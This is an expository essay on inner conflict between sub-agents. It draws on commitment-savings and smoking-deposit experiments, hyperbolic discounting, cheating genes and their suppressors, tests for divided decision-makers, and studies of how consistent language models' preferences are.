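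After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group offered the account than in the group with no visit. That difference is about 81% of what customers had at the start, and the average includes everyone who turned the account down. But even if the account had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large in up to one experiment in ten. The gap between the two groups that got a visit was only 288 pesos, which chance could easily explain. The result is clearer for the share of people who raised their savings, because a few large savers affect it less. People offered the account were 6.4 percentage points more likely than those who got only the visit to raise their savings by over a fifth.

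By the end of the year, 110 of the accounts locked until a set date had reached that date, and the owners of 109 left their money in. They could have withdrawn it to spend, so the wish to save seems to have taken over. However, half of all the locked accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, or $2, so some of these owners had almost nothing to take out. The lock prevented withdrawals but didn't require further deposits. Automatic transfers would have ensured those deposits, but only two of the 202 customers arranged them, and many said they didn't use their ordinary accounts regularly enough to do so.

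Some customers may have wanted the lock as protection against a husband rather than a later self. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports a later result from the same 1,777 customers. Married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances if they were offered a locked account. Protection against husbands can't be the whole explanation, because Ashraf and colleagues found that single women were, if anything, more likely than married women to open an account.

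### Deposits that smokers lose if they fail to quit

The same bank later tried a harsher contract. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes an account into which smokers paid their own money for six months. They got it all back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine. If they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave the money to charity.

The bank's marketers recruited 2,000 smokers on the street and offered the contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. Only 83 (11%) signed. By the end they had an average of about 550 pesos at stake, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time, but about two thirds of them still failed.

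Those who failed had deposited 277 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. Halfway through the six months, only about one in ten of those who failed was still making deposits. They could stop depositing without breaking the contract, and so escape most of its force.

The argument that long-term motives beat myopic ones depends on the myopic motive not resisting a restriction that starts next month. In these experiments, it didn't have to resist in advance, because both the savings account and the smoking contract needed the person's help again after they began, and by then the wish to spend or smoke was back. Selling a piano needs no further help, so it would work better against W's rival than either of these contracts.

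A year after the offers, and six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone it could find. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group that got only advice on quitting. In the control group, between about 9% and 15% passed, depending on how one counts those who weren't tested. By then nobody would lose money by smoking, so a temporary restraint may have weakened the habit for longer than the restraint lasted.

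It is doubtful whether the contract was responsible for all of this. In the third and largest round of the experiment, the pass rates among people who took the surprise test were:

| Group | Share who passed |
|---|---|
| Offered the contract and signed | 24% |
| Offered the contract and refused | 18% |
| Control group | 14% |

About 59 of the 315 people tested in the group offered the contract passed, compared with 43 if they had passed at the control group's rate. But only nine of the 59 had signed it. Even if all nine would otherwise have failed, signing accounts for only nine of the 16 extra passes. Giné and colleagues suggest that knowing about the contract may have encouraged some people to try to quit without it. With numbers this small, the difference could also be due to luck. The paper discloses that Karlan is president of a company that offers such contracts online.

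Most people in both experiments turned down the chance to bind themselves, and most of the smokers who took it failed to quit. Some of those who refused may have had no conflict to settle or expected to manage without help. Others may have refused because the wish to smoke was strong when the marketer approached them. For most of the smokers who signed, the conflict went on. A few may have ended it, but a single test after six months can't show that they never smoked again.

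### Why short-term motives come back

The psychiatrist George Ainslie's explanation of why short-term motives survive so many attempts to suppress them starts from how people value delayed rewards. Ashraf and colleagues cite his work among the evidence that people are more impatient about delays that start now than about equally long delays in the future, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting.

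A simple version divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose a party is worth 6 and would ruin the next day's work, which is worth 10. A week beforehand, the party is worth 6/8 = 0.75 and the work 10/9 ≈ 1.11, so the person plans to stay home. On the evening itself, the party is worth 6 and the work 10/2 = 5, so the person goes. If each day of delay instead halved a reward's value, the party would be worth more than the work at both times, and the person would never have planned to stay home.

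On Ainslie's account, the wish to party survives because it wins and is rewarded whenever a party is close, however firmly the person prefers to work at all other times. The wish to work can win only by acting in advance, and it must do so again before each party.

Ashraf and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their survey. They asked customers to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and later between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27.5% were more impatient about the first choice, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, and 19.8% were more impatient about the second. The researchers think the second group's answers are mostly noise, in which case some of the first group's answers probably are too.

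But women who were more impatient about the first choice were about 16 percentage points more likely to open a locked account, as one would expect of people who know that they will change their minds. The statistical evidence for this link is fairly weak, and the researchers found no clear link among men. Hyperbolic discounting may therefore explain why some people's plans keep failing, but just over half of the customers showed no such reversal in either direction.

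### Personal rules as a truce

People also restrain themselves without a bank's help by making personal rules, such as never going to a party before a working day. Ainslie argues that such rules work by making each choice a precedent for later ones.

Suppose a party happens every week, and the person believes that going tonight means going to the next six as well. They must then compare seven parties with seven days of work. On the first evening, the parties are worth 6 + 6/8 + 6/15 and so on, and the days of work are worth 10/2 + 10/9 + 10/16 and so on.

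| When the person decides | Value of partying | Value of working |
|---|---|---|
| A week before a single party | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| On the evening, counting only that party | 6 | 5 |
| On the evening, counting seven weekly parties | 7.94 | 8.00 |

The person now stays home, even though tonight's party is just as attractive as before. With six parties instead of seven, they would still go.

A rule of this kind is a truce between successive selves. Each self would most like to go out tonight and have all later selves stay in, but it stays in because a lapse would give them a reason to stop expecting the rule to hold. Ngo relies on a similar expectation when he suggests that an agent may keep its past selves' promises so that its future selves keep the promises it makes.

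The truce breaks down if the person can treat tonight as an exception. If the party is for a friend's birthday, the person may think that going won't affect next week, and the choice is again 6 against 5. A rule against all parties before working days is easier to keep than a rule against too many parties, because the person can't break it without noticing.

But a strict rule also forbids some things the person would want to do whenever they thought about them. If a wedding party is worth 12 on the day, it is worth 12/8 = 1.5 a week beforehand, which is more than the 1.11 for the day's work, but the rule still forbids going.

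The wish to party survives this arrangement and is satisfied on the evenings the rule leaves free. Of the four endings, this truce is most like a coalition, though only the fear of later lapses enforces it. It could work for any agent that faces the same choice repeatedly and treats its own past behaviour as a guide to its future. It therefore doesn't suit W and M well if they favour different actions at the same moment. An agent that considers only tonight also couldn't keep a truce, because keeping one requires thinking about the whole series of choices.

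### How a cheating gene spreads

Like sub-agents, genes share a body, and most of them reach the next generation only if that body reproduces. An animal usually carries two copies of each gene and passes one at random to each offspring. If the copies differ, each version should reach about half the offspring. Some genes bias this process and reach more than half, such as a linked group of genes in mice called the t haplotype.

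Suppose an animal would normally have ten offspring. A gene that biases inheritance in its own favor reduces this to seven but is passed to 90% of them. It therefore reaches 6.3 offspring on average, while an ordinary gene, passed to half the offspring of a healthy animal, reaches 5. The biased gene spreads through the population even though it harms every animal that carries it.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, give the general condition. If the cheat destroys a fraction c of the offspring and gets into a fraction (1 + t)/2 of the rest, it spreads when

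c < t(1 − c).

In the example, c is 0.3 and t is 0.8, so the right-hand side is 0.56 and the cheat spreads. If nothing stops it, every animal eventually carries two copies. The gene then has no advantage, because no honest version is left to cheat, and every animal has seven offspring instead of ten.

### Why the other genes suppress it

An ordinary gene elsewhere in the animal's genome also loses when the number of offspring falls from 10 to 7, because it reaches 3.5 of them instead of 5. Suppose a mutation turns one such gene into a suppressor that silences the cheat but reduces the number of offspring by 5%. The animal then has 9.5 offspring and the suppressor reaches 4.75 of them rather than 3.5, so it spreads.

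In Scott and West's basic model, a suppressor spreads whenever silencing the cheat harms the animal less than the cheat does. The cheat then loses its advantage and disappears from the population. This assumes the suppressor is active only when the cheat is present. If the suppressor is always active, the silenced cheat can remain in the population.

Scott and West were testing an idea from the biologist Leigh, who compared the genome to a parliament. Leigh called the few genes that gain from a distortion the "cabal" and all the others the "commonwealth". Because the commonwealth is much larger, it is more likely to produce the mutation that decides the conflict.

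If suppressing a cheat reduces an animal's offspring by 5%, a cheat that reduces them by only 3% can spread without being suppressed. But a mutant version that does more damage may also get into more offspring, and if so, it will replace the milder one. Selection can make the cheat more harmful in this way until an animal that suppresses it has more offspring than one that doesn't. Scott and West conclude that most cheats will either have little effect on the animal or be suppressed.

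Suppressors take time to appear, so Scott and West also worked out how much distortion there would be on average while new cheats and suppressors kept arising. If the two arise at the same rate per gene, the average is about

k × θ/(1 − θ),

where k is the distortion that an unsuppressed cheat causes and θ is the cabal's share of the genome. They estimate that about 4% of the genes in a human female belong to the cabal that would gain from having more daughters than sons. With θ at 0.04, the average distortion is about 4% of k. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate makes no difference, because it speeds up cheats and suppressors equally.

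In some fruit flies, certain genes on the X chromosome kill sperm that carry a Y, so males with these genes father mostly daughters. Biologists have found suppressors, on the Y or on other chromosomes, in most species with such a gene. In experiments on two fruit fly species, populations exposed to one of these genes evolved suppression. Crosses between species sometimes produce far too many offspring of one sex because the hybrids have inherited such a gene without its suppressor. The gene must already have been present, but suppressed, in one of the parent species.

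Scott and West leave out cheats that gain without altering the animal's traits. One fruit fly gene, for example, gains by disrupting the development of rival sperm. Their model therefore explains why cheats seldom distort an animal's traits, but doesn't imply that all cheating stops.

### How far the parliament resembles a mind

The genes that stop a cheat remain separate, and none of them takes over. They share a rule that a random draw decides which copy each offspring gets. The genome is therefore a coalition whose majority enforces the rule. In the elimination game, a majority that removed a rival might then fight over what was left. Genes have less to fight over, because a fair draw gives each of them the same chance of reaching every offspring.

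The parts of a mind sometimes have a common interest of this kind. Suppose M keeps the person up late playing the piano, and tiredness takes a total of nine hours a month from the writing, running and overtime sub-agents. If enforcing a bedtime would take only four hours from those three, they all gain from it as long as they share the loss fairly. If M's late nights take only three hours from them, they lose less by putting up with the late nights. Neither case gives the three a reason to sell the piano, since M does them no special harm by playing in the afternoon.

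This doesn't help W and M settle how to divide 100 free hours, because there are only two of them and neither has a majority. With θ at 0.5, Scott and West's formula gives an average distortion of k, the full amount. There is also no timetable that most of a person's sub-agents would want to defend, whereas most genes share an interest in a healthy animal.

The arrangement among genes can arise without foresight because natural selection acts on mutations in many animals over many generations. Scott and West cite one suppressor that went from rare to universal in about five generations. A person has only one life, so any equivalent would have to come from repeated experience, as when several exhausted mornings lead to an earlier bedtime.

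### Conflict in a brain that serves one purpose

A cheating gene can spread even when it harms the animal, because it gets into more than its share of the offspring. Parts of a brain can't reproduce separately from the animal, so we might expect natural selection to make them cooperate smoothly. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) point out that people often explain behaviour by inner conflict, yet conflict looks like a handicap for an animal that could decide without it.

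Livnat and Pippenger analysed the structure of decision-making mathematically and found that, given natural limits on what a brain can do, the best possible brain may consist of conflicting agents even though the brain as a whole has a single purpose. They conclude that conflict can emerge within a group even when natural selection acts only on the group as a whole.

A simple example, separate from their mathematics, shows how a limit on computation could have this effect. Suppose a person's only aim is to finish a musical in 100 free hours. It needs 50 hours of writing and 50 of composing, and words are useless without music to go with them. No part of the person's brain can keep track of both. One part, W, tracks only the hours of writing left, and another, M, tracks only the hours of composing left. Each pushes for its own activity with a strength equal to the number of hours it has left,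 and the next hour goes to whichever pushes harder.

1. At the start both push with a strength of 50, so the person alternates between the two activities.
2. After 40 hours, a computer fault destroys ten hours' worth of music. W now pushes with a strength of 30 and M with 40.
3. M therefore gets the next ten hours. The two are level again, and the person alternates until the time runs out.

The person ends with 45 hours' worth of words and 45 of music, so the musical is 90% complete. No other use of the remaining time would have achieved more.

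| What happens after the fault | Words | Music | Share of the musical complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and M keep competing | 45 hours | 45 hours | 90% |
| The person alternates regardless | 50 hours | 40 hours | 80% |
| W takes over | 50 hours | 10 hours | 20% |

W could do better by the musical only if it knew when to give way, which would require knowing how the music was going. Since it doesn't know that, the most useful thing it can do is push for writing and leave the rest to its competition with M. If W got rid of M, the person would have a full set of lyrics and hardly any tunes. But someone who observed only W would conclude that it wanted nothing but writing and would be better off without M.

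The conflict in this example exists only because of the limit. A part that could keep both numbers in mind would finish just as much of the musical without any competition. Whether a brain should develop such a part depends on how many resources the extra capacity requires and how much time the competition wastes. The competition wastes no time in the example, but real people may lose hours to dithering.

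Here the division lasts because it serves the whole, and a takeover would be a malfunction. Livnat and Pippenger show that conflicting parts can be the best design, but this doesn't mean that any particular conflict is useful. A smoker who keeps relapsing probably doesn't benefit from being divided. W and M might also have grown out of separate rewards, such as praise for an early story and applause at a concert, without serving any shared purpose.

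The argument applies best to agents that are judged from outside by their overall results. A company's owners might assign one team to raise sales and another to cut costs, because no manager can follow both closely. The owners gain from the teams' disagreements as long as neither team can shut the other down. If one did, falling profits might lead the owners to restore the other. Natural selection can correct a brain in a similar way, but only over generations.

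## Third dispute: whether a divided agent looks unified

Someone who saw only a record of the hours spent on the musical would not guess that two parts of the person had competed for that time. How much an observer can learn about an agent's parts from its choices depends mainly on whether one part has won, the parts have merged, or they remain divided.

### Endings that leave no trace

A completed takeover leaves the person with one utility function, W's, and a merger with fixed weights also leaves one function, such as 2w + m. In the month of building work, an observer could learn which function the person follows, but not where it came from. A person who never had separate parts and likes writing twice as much as music would make the same choices as the merged agent.

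A merger of sub-agents is no easier to spot when their weights shift with new information. The merged agent could write much more after a publisher accepts its work, but so could a single agent that had been unsure whether writing was worth pursuing.

### Traces of a lasting division

A committee with vetoes tends to keep its current timetable, and so does a person who merely finds change tiresome, but two further offers can distinguish them. Suppose the person changes the timetable only for a total gain of more than five hours. They will reject one extra hour of writing that takes no time from music, but accept 20 extra hours of writing that take one hour from music. W and M would accept the first offer, because M loses nothing, and reject the second, because M loses an hour.

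If W and M take turns in control, the person may pay a neighbour on Monday to lock the piano away and pay again on Tuesday to get it back. Somebody who just likes variety has no reason to pay to have the piano locked away.

Turn-taking can also show up in how often the person chooses each activity. Suppose W controls 60% of evenings and ranks writing above music above television, while M controls the rest and ranks music above television above writing. The person then chooses writing over music 60% of the time, music over television every time, and writing over television 60% of the time. The last figure would be odd for a single agent that prefers writing to music and sometimes slips. That agent would prefer writing to television more strongly than it prefers music to television, so it should choose writing over television at least as reliably as it chooses music over television.

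Three sub-agents that take equal turns can produce an outright cycle:

- W ranks writing first, then music, then running.
- M ranks music first, then running, then writing.
- R ranks running first, then writing, then music.

The person chooses writing over music, music over running, and running over writing, each two thirds of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation that majorities can form such a cycle to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. Two sub-agents can't produce a cycle, because the one with more evenings decides every majority.

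A standoff differs in that the timetable can change when only the sub-agents' threats change. M has power over W partly because M could delete the manuscript. If a friend happens to keep a copy, M loses that threat, though the person has no more free hours than before and likes writing and music as much as ever. A single maximiser would have no reason to change the timetable, so if writing rises from 45 hours to 55, the cause is probably the shift in power between M and W. The observer would still have to rule out that the person had been afraid of losing the manuscript in a fire and, now that a copy exists, finds writing more worthwhile.

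Economists who study families call something like the friend's copy a distribution factor, meaning that it affects who gets their way but not what anyone wants or can afford. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, worked out what researchers can test with such factors when prices don't vary.

Two distribution factors are more informative than one because, if both act only through the balance between W and M, they must shift all the activities in the same proportions. If the copy adds four hours of writing and takes three from music and one from running, another such change that adds two hours of writing should take an hour and a half from music and half an hour from running.

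### A test built for couples

Prices allow a stricter test. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) asked how a household's purchases should respond to prices, however its members settle their conflicts. They assumed only that the result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no member could be made better off without making another worse off.

The test uses compensated price responses, which measure how purchases of one good change when another becomes more expensive and the buyer gets just enough extra money to afford the original purchases. For one person with a fixed amount of free time, the time an activity takes can serve as its price.

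Suppose a person has 100 hours, of which W controls 60 and M controls 40. Each spends half its hours on its own activity and half on running, whatever the prices. The person therefore writes for 30 hours, plays music for 20 and runs for 50.

1. Writing starts to take 10% longer, and the person gets three extra hours to make up for it. Music gets 20% of 103 hours, or 20.6, a rise of 0.6.
2. Music starts to take 10% longer instead, and the person gets two extra hours. Writing gets 30% of 102 hours, or 30.6, which is also a rise of 0.6.

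The two responses match because W's and M's shares of the time are fixed, so the person behaves like one maximiser. For any single maximiser, both responses measure how well writing and music replace each other, which is the same in either direction. Both equal the same second derivative of the least time the person needs to reach a given utility. The matrix, or square table, of every activity's response to every price is therefore symmetric.

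Suppose the first price change also weakens W, perhaps because a wish that yields fewer pages influences the person less. W's share falls from 60% to 58%. Music then gets 21% of 103 hours, about 21.6, a rise of 1.6 hours. If slower music doesn't change the shares, writing still rises by only 0.6 hours in the other case, so the table is no longer symmetric.

The asymmetry has a particular form. At the original prices, each percentage point of control that passes from W to M takes half an hour from writing, adds half an hour to music and leaves running alone. This is true whichever price caused the shift. The matrix of responses is therefore

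S = Σ + uvᵀ,

where Σ is symmetric, u lists how each activity responds to a shift in control, and v lists how much each price shifts control. Every column of uvᵀ is a multiple of u, which is what mathematicians mean by a matrix of rank one. A third sub-agent would add a second independent way for control to shift, so the extra matrix could have rank two.

Researchers have nearly always rejected symmetry for households with several members. Tests of what families in rich countries buy have supported efficiency more than tests of household production in poor countries have.

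Applying the test to W and M would require a record of how one person spent their time over many months, during which the costs of different activities changed independently. The record would have to cover at least five activities, because with four or fewer, any asymmetry fits the rank-one formula. For three sub-agents, it would have to cover at least seven. The person's tastes would also have to stay the same throughout, which is unlikely over such a long period. If practice makes the person enjoy music more, the responses could be asymmetric without any bargaining.

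Efficiency is probably the hardest condition to meet. W and M might waste 15 hours a month on dithering, and the formula doesn't cover waste. A divided person could therefore fail both the test for one maximiser and the test for two efficient bargainers.

### Why inconsistency proves so little

Without prices, an observer might look for inconsistent choices and attribute them to different sub-agents. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, showed how easy this is. They considered someone who picks one option from every possible menu, and asked how many rankings are needed so that each pick is the best available option under at least one ranking.

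Explaining a person's choices among n options never takes more than n − 1 rankings. Suppose someone chooses writing when writing, music, running and gardening are all available. Three rankings are enough, each with a different one of writing, music and gardening first and running second. Whenever the person picks writing, music or gardening, the ranking headed by that activity explains the choice. If they pick running from a smaller menu, at least one other activity is missing, and running is the best available option in the ranking headed by that activity.

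These three rankings would explain the choices of someone who decided by rolling dice. Kalai and colleagues also proved that as the number of options, n, grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. Because nine sub-agents can explain any choices among ten activities, an explanation is informative only if it needs fewer, such as two.

Even two rankings needn't mean two sub-agents. Kalai and colleagues discuss a diner who picks chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. It takes two rankings of the dishes to explain both choices. But the diner may just want a good meal, and see frog's legs on the menu as a sign that the kitchen can cook a steak well.

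Explaining a real compromise can take far too many rankings. A person might be offered different selections from 100 timetables, ordered from the most writing to the most music, and always choose the middle one on offer. W and M could produce this behaviour if they had equal influence, but explaining it by separate rankings takes more than 40 of them and perhaps as many as 91. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that two opposed motives, balanced anew in each choice, may be a better explanation. Their method allows only one ranking to decide each choice, so it fits sub-agents that take turns better than sub-agents that bargain.

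*Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2004) describes a more restrictive approach, which applies a fixed set of rules in a fixed order. Suppose W first strikes out any entertainment if another option would leave at least two more hours for writing, and M then picks the most musical option left. An opera takes five hours, a concert four and a record at home three. The person picks the opera over the concert and the concert over the record. But when the choice is between the opera and the record, W strikes out the opera, so the person picks the record. These choices form a cycle, even though W and M follow the same procedure every evening.

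Because the rules and their order are fixed, this approach can't explain every pattern of choice. But an undivided music lover with a rule of thumb about late nights would make the same choices, and several different pairs of rules usually fit the same set of choices.

### Parts that are rarely triggered

An agent can also look more unified than it is. An observer who followed Bob, the vegan, from January to November would see no conflict between his veganism and his devotion to his family. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* calls such preferences latent and suggests that they become active at particular moments, such as when something threatens them.

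If a part of a person affects their behaviour on one day in 200, at random, an observer who watches for 100 days has a 61% chance of missing it, and one who watches for a year still has a 16% chance. In practice the trigger usually isn't random. The essay considers a simple model in which each action serves one preference, drawn with odds that depend on the situation. In a supermarket, the draw nearly always favours Bob's veganism, so an observer who watched him shop for another year would learn almost nothing about his family.

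When Bob eats the chicken at Christmas, the observer still can't be sure that he is divided. An agent with a single utility function that includes both animals and family harmony would look just as simple until the two conflicted. Bob's later gift to an animal charity doesn't settle the question either, since a single agent that gives up some of one good may make up for it elsewhere.

Latency also makes takeovers hard to confirm. A person who hasn't played for ten years may have lost the wish to play, or may still have it but not have been near a piano. If they sit down at a piano in a hotel lobby and join a band a month later, W's apparent takeover was only a long period of control.

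### How consistent language models' choices are

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many more times than a person would tolerate. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked most questions ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility with random variation around it, and checked how well these utilities predicted the choices.

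In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That suggests the utilities capture something beyond the forced choices, though they leave many answers unexplained.

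One part of the same study shows that such consistency reveals little about a model's internal structure. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce very different rankings, and the prompt determines which one a researcher measures. This doesn't make the politicians sub-agents, since a model can play a character without having that character's goals.

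Smaller changes of setting can also affect choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term options in eight framings. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others barely changed.

The order of the options also affects the answers. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always picked whichever option was labeled A. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference, so they averaged over the two orders. That interpretation is plausible in this example, but averaging can also make answers look more orderly than they are.

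Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, measured this effect by asking five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, such as physical harm and disloyalty. Each model compared all 21 pairs of kinds at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. Wasson and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each option instead of sampling answers.

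In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable answer for every pair. The model gave that answer a probability of at least 90% for every pair in only eight sets. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether each set's answers could come from a mixture of several rankings, as they would if different sub-agents took turns.

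| Model | Sets that fit one decisive ranking | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings | Averaged answers fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | No |

When results were averaged over severity and order, four of the five models also had a single overall ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so these results may not apply to models that deliberate.

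The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A set passes Wasson and colleagues' test for a single ranking only if none of its 35 groups of three forms a cycle. If each group independently had a 1% chance of forming a cycle, only about 70% of sets would pass. The real groups overlap, so they aren't independent, but a 60% pass rate is still consistent with cycles being rare.

Chawla and colleagues argue that the remaining inconsistencies are structured, and that Mazeika and colleagues were wrong to treat them as noise around one ranking. They tested seven models on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, with 50 items per task. They looked for the pattern that W and M produced with television, in which a higher-ranked option wins less often than it should. In nearly every case they found more of it than equal noise around a single ranking could explain, even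 with the question's wording and order fixed.

This test doesn't quite refute *Utility Engineering*, which allows the utility of some outcomes to vary more than that of others. If writing appeals to someone slightly more than music on average, but its appeal changes wildly from day to day, that person might be undivided and still choose music over television every time and writing over television only 60% of the time. An outright cycle is harder to explain this way, because no set of average utilities can produce one. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

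Chawla and colleagues, who describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five.

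But OLMo 3 7B also needed nearly five rankings for the populations of American cities, where rival goals seem unlikely to be involved. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its population rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. If ignorance can produce several rankings of cities, those on a moral question needn't come from several sets of values.

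Wasson and colleagues' results also count against the parliament, since only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. A mixture can still predict choices fairly well without fitting them exactly. But Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled across four wordings and both orders, and pooling of this kind made Gemini's answers look like a mixture when none of its separate sets did.

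These three studies offered options only in pairs, so they would have missed the diner who switches to steak because frog's legs are on the menu. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also tests for independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that such extra options make no difference. The models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for avoiding cycles, but of the conditions tested, they met independence least well.

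A model's internal activity can provide evidence beyond its choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple predictors to estimate an outcome's utility from this activity, and the predictors worked better in larger models. This suggests that the model represents something close to a single scale of value. But a single scale, like the one used by the brain's switch, could still combine separate cravings and plans.

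Chawla and colleagues accept that their rankings describe only how a model behaves, and suggest looking for signs of the rankings in its internal activity or written reasoning. If researchers could weaken one ranking by intervening inside the model, without affecting the others, they would have much better evidence that the ranking corresponds to a separate part of the model.
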